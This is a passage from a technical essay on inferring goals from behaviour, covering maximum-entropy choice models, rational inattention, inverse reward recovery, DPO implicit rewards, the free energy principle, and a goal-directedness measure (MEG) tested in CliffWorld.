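An observer who builds as-if models can block the reversal by assuming from the start that the system pursues its objective well, which rules out perverse planners. The complexity penalty still does less to single out a goal than one might hope. The shortest description of all the chess program's moves may well be "whatever a good search for a win would choose". The goal of making exactly those moves then takes only a few more lines to describe than the goal of winning. A penalty on length would favour winning, but by a small margin that depends on the language used for the descriptions.

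Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely. The observer cannot learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people constantly judge one another's wants and failings and often agree. The most common assumption in machine learning is that people choose better actions more often and make mistakes at random. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is too strong for humans, whose mistakes follow patterns. If the woman gives in to a cigarette every evening, an observer who assumes her lapses are random will conclude that she wants to smoke in the evening.

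## Maximum entropy models of choice

An observer who expects a system to favour better actions, but not always to take the best one, needs a rule for how often it will take each. The usual rule makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its utility. The observer can derive this rule without assuming anything about how the system chooses, by asking what to predict when they know only the system's average utility.

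### Jaynes's principle and the exponential rule

The physicist Edwin Jaynes set out the reasoning in 1957. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, recounts that Jaynes had come across Claude Shannon's work on communication in the Princeton library as a graduate student. Shannon had derived a measure of uncertainty, entropy, from a few axioms. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is

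$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely. Under Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, someone who knows something about a system, but not enough to fix the probabilities, should adopt the highest-entropy distribution that agrees with what they know, because any other would favour some outcomes without grounds. Someone who knows only the list of outcomes should treat them as equally likely.

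Jaynes used the maximum entropy principle to rederive statistical mechanics, in which physicists predict the behaviour of vast numbers of particles from a few averages, such as their average energy. On this view, the probabilities describe what the physicist knows, and the particles need not be random. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, warned against the "Mind Projection Fallacy" of mistaking probabilities for physical causes.

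The same method applies to choices. Suppose an observer assigns a utility $u(a)$ to each action $a$ and knows only that the system's choices have an average utility of $K$. The observer should maximise $H(p)$ under two constraints: the probabilities add up to 1, and the average utility is $K$. Lagrange's method handles the constraints by adding each one to the quantity being maximised, multiplied by an unknown number:

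$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) + \beta\Big(\sum_a p(a)\,u(a) - K\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_a p(a) - 1\Big)$$

At the maximum, a tiny change in any $p(a)$ leaves $\mathcal{L}$ unchanged, so

$$-\log p(a) - 1 + \beta u(a) + \mu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(b)}}$$

Economists call this formula the multinomial logit, physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and machine learning researchers call it the softmax. The multiplier $\beta$ is the rationality parameter, and its value is the one that makes the average equal $K$.

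Say a program has three actions with payoffs 0, 1 and 2, and its average payoff is 1.5. Writing $x = e^\beta$, the condition on the average is

$$\frac{x + 2x^2}{1 + x + x^2} = 1.5$$

which simplifies to $x^2 - x - 3 = 0$. The positive solution is $x \approx 2.30$, so $\beta \approx 0.83$ and the probabilities are about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. Many other distributions also average 1.5. The program could take the worst action a quarter of the time and the best action otherwise, or it could never take the worst and divide its choices equally between the other two. These distributions have entropies of 0.56 and 0.69, while the exponential one has 0.90.

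The modeller in this derivation maximises entropy, and the payoff appears only in a constraint. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 could instead be the lumps of sugar that customers in a café put in their tea. An owner who knew only that the average was 1.5 would make the same prediction, without supposing that anybody was trying to consume as much sugar as possible. If the average were 0.5, $\beta$ would be about −0.83 and the probabilities of 0 and 2 would swap. If the average were 1, as it is when people choose uniformly at random, $\beta$ would be 0.

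The multiplier $\beta$ is the rate at which the highest possible entropy falls as the known average payoff rises. If the average rises from 1.50 to 1.51, the highest possible entropy falls by about 0.008. The value of $\beta$ depends on the units of utility, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product $\beta u$. For the billiard player whose easy shot is worth 0.9 expected points and whose hard shot is worth 1.2, the model predicts that the player will choose the hard shot 57% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 95% of the time if $\beta$ is 10.

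Other ways to reason from an average are also defensible. For example, one could treat every set of three probabilities as equally plausible, discard those that don't give an average of 1.5, and take the mean of the rest. This gives exactly 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8, which is close to Jaynes's answer but not exponential. The exponential form therefore comes partly from the decision to maximise entropy, not only from the facts about the program.

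### Noise in the chooser's utilities

Economists usually derive the formula from the random utility model, which Daniel McFadden largely developed. The chooser's total utility for an option is $u(a) + \varepsilon_a$, but the researcher sees only $u(a)$. The term $\varepsilon_a$ covers everything else that matters to the chooser, such as a liking for window seats, so the choice looks random to the researcher even if the chooser has no doubts.

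Suppose the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with the density $\exp(-\varepsilon - e^{-\varepsilon})$. Option $a$ wins if every rival's total falls below its own, which happens with probability

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon}\exp\Big(-e^{-\varepsilon}\sum_b e^{u(b)-u(a)}\Big)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\sum_b e^{u(b)-u(a)}} = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{u(b)}}$$

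The substitution $z = e^{-\varepsilon}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-cz}\,dz = 1/c$, where $c$ is the sum over $b$. Dividing the noise by $\beta$ gives the general rule, so a larger $\beta$ now means smaller hidden influences.

The weak point is the assumption that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, point out that independent noise produces the logit only if it has this distribution, and that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why it should. A partial defence is that the largest of many random draws tends towards a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of draw. The assumption would therefore suit someone who views dozens of flats in each district and then compares the best from each, but it is harder to defend for a choice between tea and coffee.

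The psychologist Duncan Luce had avoided the question in 1959 by starting from an axiom about behaviour. As Rodríguez explains, Luce required only that the odds of choosing one option over another not depend on what else is on offer. The formula follows from this axiom, but the axiom does not explain why anyone would choose that way.

### Paying for information or control

Matějka and McKay derive the rule from a chooser who does not know the payoffs and has to pay to find out. An employer, for example, must decide how long to interview job candidates and what to ask them. Matějka and McKay measure information by how much it reduces the entropy of the employer's beliefs, and charge $\lambda$ for each unit. An employer who spends optimally will choose candidate $i$, whose true value is $v_i$, with probability

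$$p_i(v) = \frac{p_i^0\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

where $p_i^0$ is the probability of choosing $i$ averaged over all the values the candidates might turn out to have. If the candidates look alike beforehand, the $p_i^0$ are equal and cancel out, which leaves the exponential rule with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The employer makes mistakes because further questions would cost more than they are worth. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) shows that a fixed limit on information leads to the same form as a price per unit, because the limit has an implicit price, namely the gain from relaxing it slightly.

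The cost can also lie in carrying out the choice. Mattsson and Weibull, in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, consider someone who must make an effort to avoid slips, and a suitable cost of effort gives the logit again. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat any departure from a default way of behaving as costly. If $p_0$ is the default, the decision-maker maximises

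$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

and the solution is $p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{\beta u(a)}$. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. When all defaults are equal, it is the entropy with its sign reversed, plus a constant.

An agent penalised for precision therefore solves almost the same problem as Jaynes's modeller. The agent maximises utility for a given entropy, the modeller maximises entropy for a given utility, and both get the exponential rule. In *Hysteresis effects of changing the parameters of noncooperative games*, Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2012) note that the formula naturally fits a player who tries to limit computation, but they base their own prediction on how a scientist outside the system should reason, not on any model of the player.

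### Many actors at once

Wolpert and colleagues apply the rule to games, in which each player $i$ has a utility $u_i$ that depends on the other players' moves. Player $i$ chooses move $x_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta_i E(u_i \mid x_i)}$, where the expectation is over the other players' moves. Each player's probabilities depend on the others', so the prediction is a set of probabilities that satisfies all the equations together. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. They first derived it for players who are perfectly rational but unsure of one another's utilities, which gives another derivation of the formula.

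A game always has at least one such equilibrium and may have several, in which case the players' history can determine which one they reach. Wolpert and colleagues describe a game in which a government gradually raises taxes on the players and then gradually removes them. The rules are then the same as at the start, but the players have moved from a poor equilibrium to one that is better for all of them.

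The economists Ellis Scharfenaker and Duncan Foley applied maximum entropy to whole markets in 2017, in a model they called quantal response statistical equilibrium. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) explains that the model starts from Adam Smith's account of competition. Firms enter trades where profits are high, which pushes profits down, and leave trades where profits are low, which lets profits recover. The researcher sees the spread of profit rates but none of the firms' decisions to enter or leave.

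Suppose a firm facing profit rate $x$ enters with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(x-m)/T})$, where $m$ is the rate at which it is equally likely to enter or leave. The number $T$, the "behaviour temperature", is the inverse of $\beta$. The researcher then looks for the joint distribution of profit rates and decisions that has the highest entropy, given the average profit rate and a figure for how strongly entry and exit push profits back. The resulting distribution of profit rates is

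$$f(x) \propto \exp\Big(H(A \mid x) - \gamma x - \rho x\,\big[f(\text{enter} \mid x) - f(\text{leave} \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

Here $H(A \mid x)$ is the entropy of the decision at rate $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\rho$ are the Lagrange multipliers for the two constraints. Near $m$, firms are divided about what to do, so the entropy is high and the last term is small. Far from $m$, nearly all do the same thing, and the last term makes such profit rates rare. The model therefore predicts a peak with tails on both sides, and the researcher can infer from the observed shape how sharply firms respond to profit. Evans and Prokopenko added prior beliefs to the model and used it to infer buying and selling decisions from house prices in Greater Sydney.

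Firms in this model do want profit. Scharfenaker (2020), in *Statistical Equilibrium Methods in Analytical Political Economy*, says that such purposes enter the mathematics as constraints on which outcomes are possible, just as physical laws do for a gas. He adds that market regularities often arise in spite of what participants intend. No firm aims at the spread of profit rates that the model predicts.

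### What a good fit reveals about mechanism

If the exponential rule fits a system's choices well and $\beta$ is clearly above zero, the observer learns that the choices follow the proposed utility and how closely, but not whether departures from perfect choice come from hidden tastes, information that is hard to obtain, slips, or the observer's own ignorance. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, noted that researchers can use the logit, or misuse it, without any theory of choice behind it.

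Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that the problem extends well beyond the logit. They replace Shannon's entropy with a broader family of information costs, and prove that every model with such a cost gives the same choice probabilities as some random utility model, and vice versa. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, establish an equivalence between a model of a chooser who weighs the benefit of fewer mistakes against the cost of reducing them and a model of how the brain represents value. Both accounts could be true, since a brain might carry out this trade-off.

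Foley, who helped to develop the market model, shows that the interpretation of a choice model can change what we conclude about people's values. In a well-known experiment, researchers give coffee mugs to half of a class and ask everyone to name a price. The owners ask for more than the others would pay, and psychologists usually conclude that owning a mug makes people value it more. In *Entropy-constrained behavior and the endowment effect*, Foley (2019) suggests that the values may not have changed. Suppose everyone values a mug at $5, chooses by the exponential rule with $T$ equal to $1, and names the price at which they would trade four times out of five. The owners will then say $6.39 and the buyers $3.61. On this account the gap comes from the randomness of choice, whereas the usual account attributes it to a difference in utility. Foley calls entropy-constrained behaviour "certainly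 not the only way" to understand the logistic curve.

Some of these accounts can give different predictions when the options change. Evans and Prokopenko describe a classic puzzle in which a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus. The company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The exponential rule now gives all three options equal probability, so the probability of driving falls from a half to a third. Matějka and McKay's chooser, who knows that the two buses are equally good, ignores the duplicate and still drives half the time. Jaynes's modeller can get either answer, depending on whether the list of outcomes has one entry for buses or two, which the maximum entropy principle does not determine.

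Matějka and McKay also prove that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which is impossible in any random utility model. For example, a woman can stay at home, for a payoff of 0.5, or go on a picnic, which pays 1 if it is fine and −1 if it rains, with each equally likely. If information costs 1 per unit, checking the forecast isn't worth it and she always stays at home. If she can also sell umbrellas, which pays 10 if it rains and −10 if it is fine, the stakes are high enough that she finds out what the weather will be, and on fine days she goes on the picnic. An observer who had seen only her earlier choices might have concluded that she disliked picnics.

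Buchanan and Foster ran a test of this kind with a worse third investment and showed that the exponential rule with fixed utilities does not describe how language models choose investments.

The problem is harder when noise and information costs are both present. For that case, Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study what a researcher could recover from unlimited data on choices. With enough observed variation in payoffs and costs, the researcher can recover the systematic part of the utilities without knowing people's prior beliefs. The researcher can also recover those beliefs if people do not differ in hidden ways. If they do, the researcher has to assume that the beliefs are not too far from the truth. If little of the model's structure is known, and no factors are known to affect only one part of it, the researcher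 can learn very little from the data.

### Sequences of decisions

A system that acts repeatedly learns things as it goes, and its early actions affect what it can do later. In 2010 the computer scientist Brian Ziebart extended the principle to such cases with causal entropy, which counts the randomness of each action given only what the system could know when it acted:

$$H(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

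The sum leaves out the randomness of the world. This affects the predicted choice between a safe action that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 2 on the toss of a coin. Both have an expected utility of 1, so a modeller who uses causal entropy gives each a probability of a half. Weighting each complete history by $e^{\beta u}$ times its natural probability, with $\beta = 1$, would instead give the gamble a probability of 61%. That calculation makes lucky histories more likely than they really are, as if the system could influence the coin.

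The policy with the highest causal entropy for a given expected utility is the soft-optimal policy. To find it, the modeller works backwards from the last decision. The soft value of an action, $Q_t$, is the utility it brings immediately plus the expected soft value $V_{t+1}$ of the situation it leads to, where

$$V_t(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q_t(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta\,(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s))}$$

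When $\beta$ is very large, $V_t$ is the value of the best action, and the calculation becomes ordinary planning. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process, where the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, for each attainable level of expected utility exactly one policy has the highest entropy, and that policy has this form.

Suppose a robot can enter a room with one exit or a room with three, and every exit leads to a payoff of 1. The modeller's rule makes routes with equal payoffs equally likely, so a soft-optimal robot enters the room with three exits three times out of four, at every positive value of $\beta$. The payoffs contain no preference for keeping options open, and the robot need not have one either, although its behaviour may look as if it does.

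### Reading a reward back out of a policy

The calculation also runs in reverse. Start with any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and look for a reward that would make it optimal. Suppose that the system receives, besides its reward, a bonus for entropy with weight $\alpha = 1/\beta$. For a single decision, set the reward to

$$r(a) = \alpha \log \pi(a)$$

A system that followed some other policy $p$ would then score

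$$\sum_a p(a)\,r(a) + \alpha H(p) = -\alpha\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The sum on the right is the KL divergence of $p$ from $\pi$, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. $\pi$ therefore scores 0 and every other policy scores less, so $\pi$ is uniquely optimal. The proof extends to sequences, with the same reward at each step.

For the program with payoffs 0, 1 and 2, this gives rewards of about −2.58, −1.58 and −0.58. These are the original payoffs minus a constant, so the method has recovered them. It would give the same three numbers for the lumps of sugar, or for a program that picked its actions with a weighted die.

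This result covers policies that sometimes act at random, and McGregor and colleagues' theorem is its counterpart for deterministic policies. Here too, a perfect fit is no evidence that a system pursues anything. The reward isn't unique either. In a single choice, adding an amount that depends only on the situation doesn't change which action is best. In a sequence of choices, the modeller can take any function $V$ of the situation that is zero at the end, then add its value before each action to that step's reward and subtract its expected value afterwards. This changes the reward assigned to each step but not the optimal policy.

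Developers of language models use a version of this result in which a reference model replaces random choice. To train a model on human preferences, they usually fit a reward function $r$ to people's judgements of which of two responses is better, then train the model to earn high reward while staying close to the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the penalty for departing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy for a prompt $x$ is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) derives a choice rule of the same form for people who face a penalty for departing from a given pattern of exposure to the options, such as what a shop puts at eye level.

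Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that $Z$ cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward function and adjust the language model directly, until the differences in this implicit reward match people's judgements. Rafailov and colleagues write $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty, so it is the inverse of the rationality parameter.

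Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 1% to 4% and lowers that of another from 2% to 1%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are about 0.14 and −0.07, apart from the shared term. The model of human judgement that Rafailov and colleagues use predicts that people prefer the first response 55% of the time. The implicit reward measures what training changed relative to the reference model. If the trained and reference models are both very likely to write a sentence, its implicit reward is near zero.

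Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, derive rewards from language models not trained on preferences. They treat the model's raw scores for possible next words as the soft values $Q$ and work back to a reward for each word. Judging responses by these rewards worked better than asking a language model to act as judge, and sometimes better than using trained reward models. Adding up the rewards over a whole response cancels the intermediate values, leaving the response's log probability and a term that depends only on the prompt. So among responses to the same prompt, those the model is more likely to produce score higher. Probability can be a good guide to quality when a model has learned from a great deal of good writing, whether or not the model aims at quality.

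*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add a small output layer that produces a score. Both kinds were trained from the same language model on the same preferences. The implicit rewards depended more on the particular words in a response, and often did worse when the wording differed from that in training. So a reward that fits the policy exactly can still be a poor record of what the human judges cared about.

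### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is an as-if account that covers far more than choice. It concerns anything that persists while remaining distinct from its surroundings, such as a cell or a brain. Such a thing has internal states and a boundary through which the outside world affects it. According to the principle, its internal states change as if they encoded beliefs about the outside world and kept those beliefs consistent with what arrives at the boundary.

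The quantity that the system supposedly minimises is variational free energy. Let $s$ be the state of the boundary, $\eta$ the state of the world outside, $p$ a model of how the two go together, and $q$ the belief about $\eta$ that an observer reads into the internal states. Then

$$F = \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(\eta, s)\big] - H(q) = -\log p(s) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid s)\big)$$

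The term $-\log p(s)$ is the surprise, which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the boundary's state. Free energy is never lower than surprise, and the two are equal when $q$ is the belief given by Bayes' rule. A system that minimised free energy would therefore look as if it were drawing sound conclusions about its surroundings. If it could also act, it would look as if it were avoiding surprises, as a mammal does when it keeps its body temperature steady.

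The first expression for $F$ is an average minus an entropy, so minimising it is Jaynes's problem again. The solution is the exponential rule with $\log p(\eta, s)$ as the utility and $\beta = 1$. *On Bayesian mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) develops this connection into a duality between the free energy principle and constrained maximum entropy. An outside observer can describe the system's states as spread out as possible, given the constraints that make it the kind of thing it is. The observer can also describe its internal states as holding beliefs about the outside world. Ramstead and colleagues say that such systems "look as if" they are estimating the causes of what they sense.

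Critics object that enthusiasts for the principle mistake features of the model for features of the system being modelled. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam will fall into step, and the mathematics lets an observer describe one clock as inferring the other's position, though nobody thinks it is. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) apply this objection to the boundary in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Statisticians draw such boundaries inside a model to show which variables carry information about which others. Treating them as the real edges of organisms and minds requires assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply.

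Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston replied in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) that they are not confusing the map with the territory. They describe the principle as a scientist's map of systems that themselves behave as if they were maps of their surroundings. Defenders also compare it to the principle of least action in physics. Experiments do not test that principle directly, but they do test the models physicists build with it. This is a fair answer for someone who uses the principle to model a bacterium, for example, and then checks the model's predictions, but it does not support the stronger claim that the bacterium, or the clock, has beliefs.

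## Measuring how well an optimisation hypothesis predicts behaviour

An observer who picks the objective after seeing the behaviour can fit any behaviour perfectly, so they learn nothing from the fit alone. They learn more if they first say what the system might be optimising, and then check how much better this predicts its choices than random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues quantify this comparison with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Like Dennett, they hold that we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it.

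### From a causal model to a score

In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be to its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or misses it.

The modeller first describes the mouse's situation with a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable's values given the variables that directly affect it. The variables here are the position of the cheese, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The position affects the other two, and the move affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues want a causal model because they think of pursuing a goal as having a certain effect on the world, and the modeller can use the arrows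 to work out what would have happened if the mouse had gone the other way.

The modeller now treats the mouse's move as a decision rather than an ordinary variable, and supposes that it optimises a utility function, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

This hypothesis must make predictions to be testable. A mouse that is after the cheese could sometimes make mistakes, so predicting that it always gets the cheese would be too strict. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every expected utility that some policy could attain, from −1 to 1 for the mouse, and for each one they take the highest-entropy policy that attains it. In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies, one for each value of β, including negative values.

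Call this set $\Pi_U$. The score is the predictive success of its best member, less that of random choice:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$, each of which has $n_D$ options and depends on the information $\mathrm{pa}_D$. The average is over the system's actual behaviour, so a policy $\pi'$ scores well if it gives high probability to the options the system chooses.

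### A mouse that succeeds four times out of five

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. (MacDermott and colleagues label the matching policy 0.8, which is its probability of success, but this doesn't affect their result.) A soft-optimal mouse moves towards the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

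This equals 0.8 when $e^{2\beta} = 4$, so $\beta = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. The score is then

$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 - \log\tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how strongly the behaviour supports a goal-directed policy over a random one. With a score of 0.19, each run typically multiplies the odds in favour of the goal-directed policy by $e^{0.19}$, or about 1.2, and 20 runs typically multiply them by 47. Each run of the perfect mouse doubles the odds, so 20 runs multiply them by more than a million.

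Setting β to 1 and measuring how well the resulting policy predicts behaviour would be simpler, but the result would depend on the units of utility. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with average log probabilities of −0.13 for utilities of ±1 and −0.018 for utilities of ±2, so doubling the utilities would make the mouse look more goal-directed. These figures fit a mouse that always succeeds. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, they would be −0.53 and −0.82, so doubling the utilities makes the prediction worse than a coin toss, which scores −0.69. MEG avoids this problem by choosing the best β for each set of utilities. When the utilities double, the best β halves, and this mouse's score stays at 0.19.

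### What the score does and doesn't respond to

Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. The number can be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. Giving the score a minus sign when the system does worse than chance would distinguish the two.

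MEG is never negative, because random choice always belongs to the set of candidate policies. It reaches its upper limit, the sum of $\log n_D$ over all decisions, when the system follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one. If several policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence. Suppose a mouse has three moves. If only one leads to cheese and the mouse always makes it, the score is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. If two moves lead to cheese and the mouse always makes one of those two, the score is $\log 3 - \log 2 \approx 0.41$.

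A system always scores zero for a utility that it cannot affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the highest-entropy policy is the uniformly random one, which predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance.

At the best β, the soft-optimal policy has the same expected utility as the system, so in a Markov decision process, the score for a given utility function depends only on how much utility the system gets. A mouse that always finds cheese on its left but only 60% of the time on its right also succeeds 80% of the time overall, so it gets the same score of 0.19 despite its bias to the left.

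Often the modeller has no particular utility function in mind. For example, they might suspect that a content recommender influences its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues let the modeller choose target variables. The score is then the highest that any utility function of those variables gets. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, a utility function can assign a higher value to getting it, a higher value to not getting it, or the same value to both. The first two give the same score and the third gives zero.

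They also prove a theorem about means and ends. If a thermostat affects the comfort of the people in a room only through the temperature, and nothing else connects its switching to their comfort, then the thermostat must look at least as goal-directed towards temperature as towards comfort. This is because we can give each temperature a utility equal to the average utility of the comfort it produces. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both utility functions, so the temperature hypothesis can make any prediction that the comfort hypothesis makes.

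MacDermott and colleagues call the temperature a pseudo-terminal goal in such a case, because the behaviour looks the same as if the device wanted that temperature for its own sake. The theorem no longer applies if the thermostat can also detect whether people are wearing coats. It might then keep the room at 18 degrees when they are and 21 when they aren't, and so look less directed towards any one temperature. Where the theorem applies, an observer can find evidence of a distant goal without looking far ahead, because the behaviour will also look directed towards the nearer variable. But the observer cannot then tell from MEG whether the nearer variable is an end or a means.

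### Computing it in CliffWorld

When the utility function is known, only β has to be found. The algorithm picks a value, computes the soft-optimal policy for it, and compares that policy's expected utility with the system's. It then raises β if the system does better and lowers it if the system does worse. The mouse's expected utility is 0.6. The soft-optimal policy has an expected utility of 0 at β = 0 and 0.76 at β = 1, and the algorithm settles at β = 0.69. Predictive accuracy has a single maximum in β, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. For a perfectly optimal system the best β is infinite, so the algorithm approaches the score without reaching it.

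When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network along with β. This search can stop short of the best fit, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal square is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

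One experiment made the optimal policy noisier by making it depart from the best action at a rate ε. The other kept the policy optimal but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. Both experiments scored each policy against the environment's reward and against the best utility function over squares that the neural network could find.

| Policy | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best utility function found |
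|---|---|---|
| Noisy, ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Noisy, ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Noisy, ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Noisy, ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Noisy, ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the noise increases, as they should. The first drop is surprisingly large. A policy that takes the best action at least nine times out of ten scores only 2.4 for the known reward, while some other utility function scores 26.1. One likely reason is that stray moves beside a cliff lose a lot of reward. The score for a known reward depends only on how much of it the agent earns, so an agent that keeps slipping onto the cliff scores no higher than a much more random one that earns the same amount.

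In the second experiment, the score for the true reward roughly halves as the goal gets larger, although it rises slightly at the end. A larger goal makes the task easier, so more policies do well and doing well is weaker evidence of optimisation. The other score hardly changes. The optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares even when there are others, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. With a single goal square, the best score the search found was 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8, which shows that the search's results are only lower bounds.

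### How much depends on the modeller

For any behaviour, there is some goal that fits it. MEG avoids this problem by letting the modeller define utility over variables that exclude the system's own actions. If the actions are included and the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it produces would therefore reveal little. A modeller would learn more by using an effect of the text, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a customer gets a refund.

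Leaving out a relevant variable can make the score misleadingly low. A recommender whose choices are strongly geared towards keeping people watching may score close to zero if the modeller measures only whether they buy anything. Dividing a variable into finer or coarser values can also change the score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and note that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

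The score also depends on which situations the system gets into. Suppose two robots have the same policy except at the front door, where one turns towards the kitchen and the other towards the hall. If both would work methodically in the kitchen and wander at random in the hall, their scores will be far apart. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in new environments from its behaviour alone, even assuming that a model of the world guides it.

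One response is to change the environment and see whether the system adapts. An earlier method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. But it requires the modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms". MacDermott and colleagues show that the method identifies an agent in the mouse example when the diagram includes such variables, but not when the same situation is drawn without them. They suggest computing MEG after deliberately changing the environment, but leave this to future work.

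Computing MEG requires more than a recording of the system's behaviour, because the algorithm must also evaluate how well other policies would do in the same environment. This may take too much computation for anything much larger than a toy problem, and the CliffWorld experiments ran on a laptop.

### Agents against devices

Random choice is an easy rival to beat. A thermostat's switching is far from random, but "it switches on below 65 degrees" predicts it as well as any goal does. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor and Shane Legg therefore used a stronger rival in *Agents and Devices*. They compare the hypothesis that a system is an agent, which acts to achieve some goal, with the hypothesis that it is a device, which responds to its inputs according to some rule. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

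$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities that the agent and device hypotheses assign to the observed actions.

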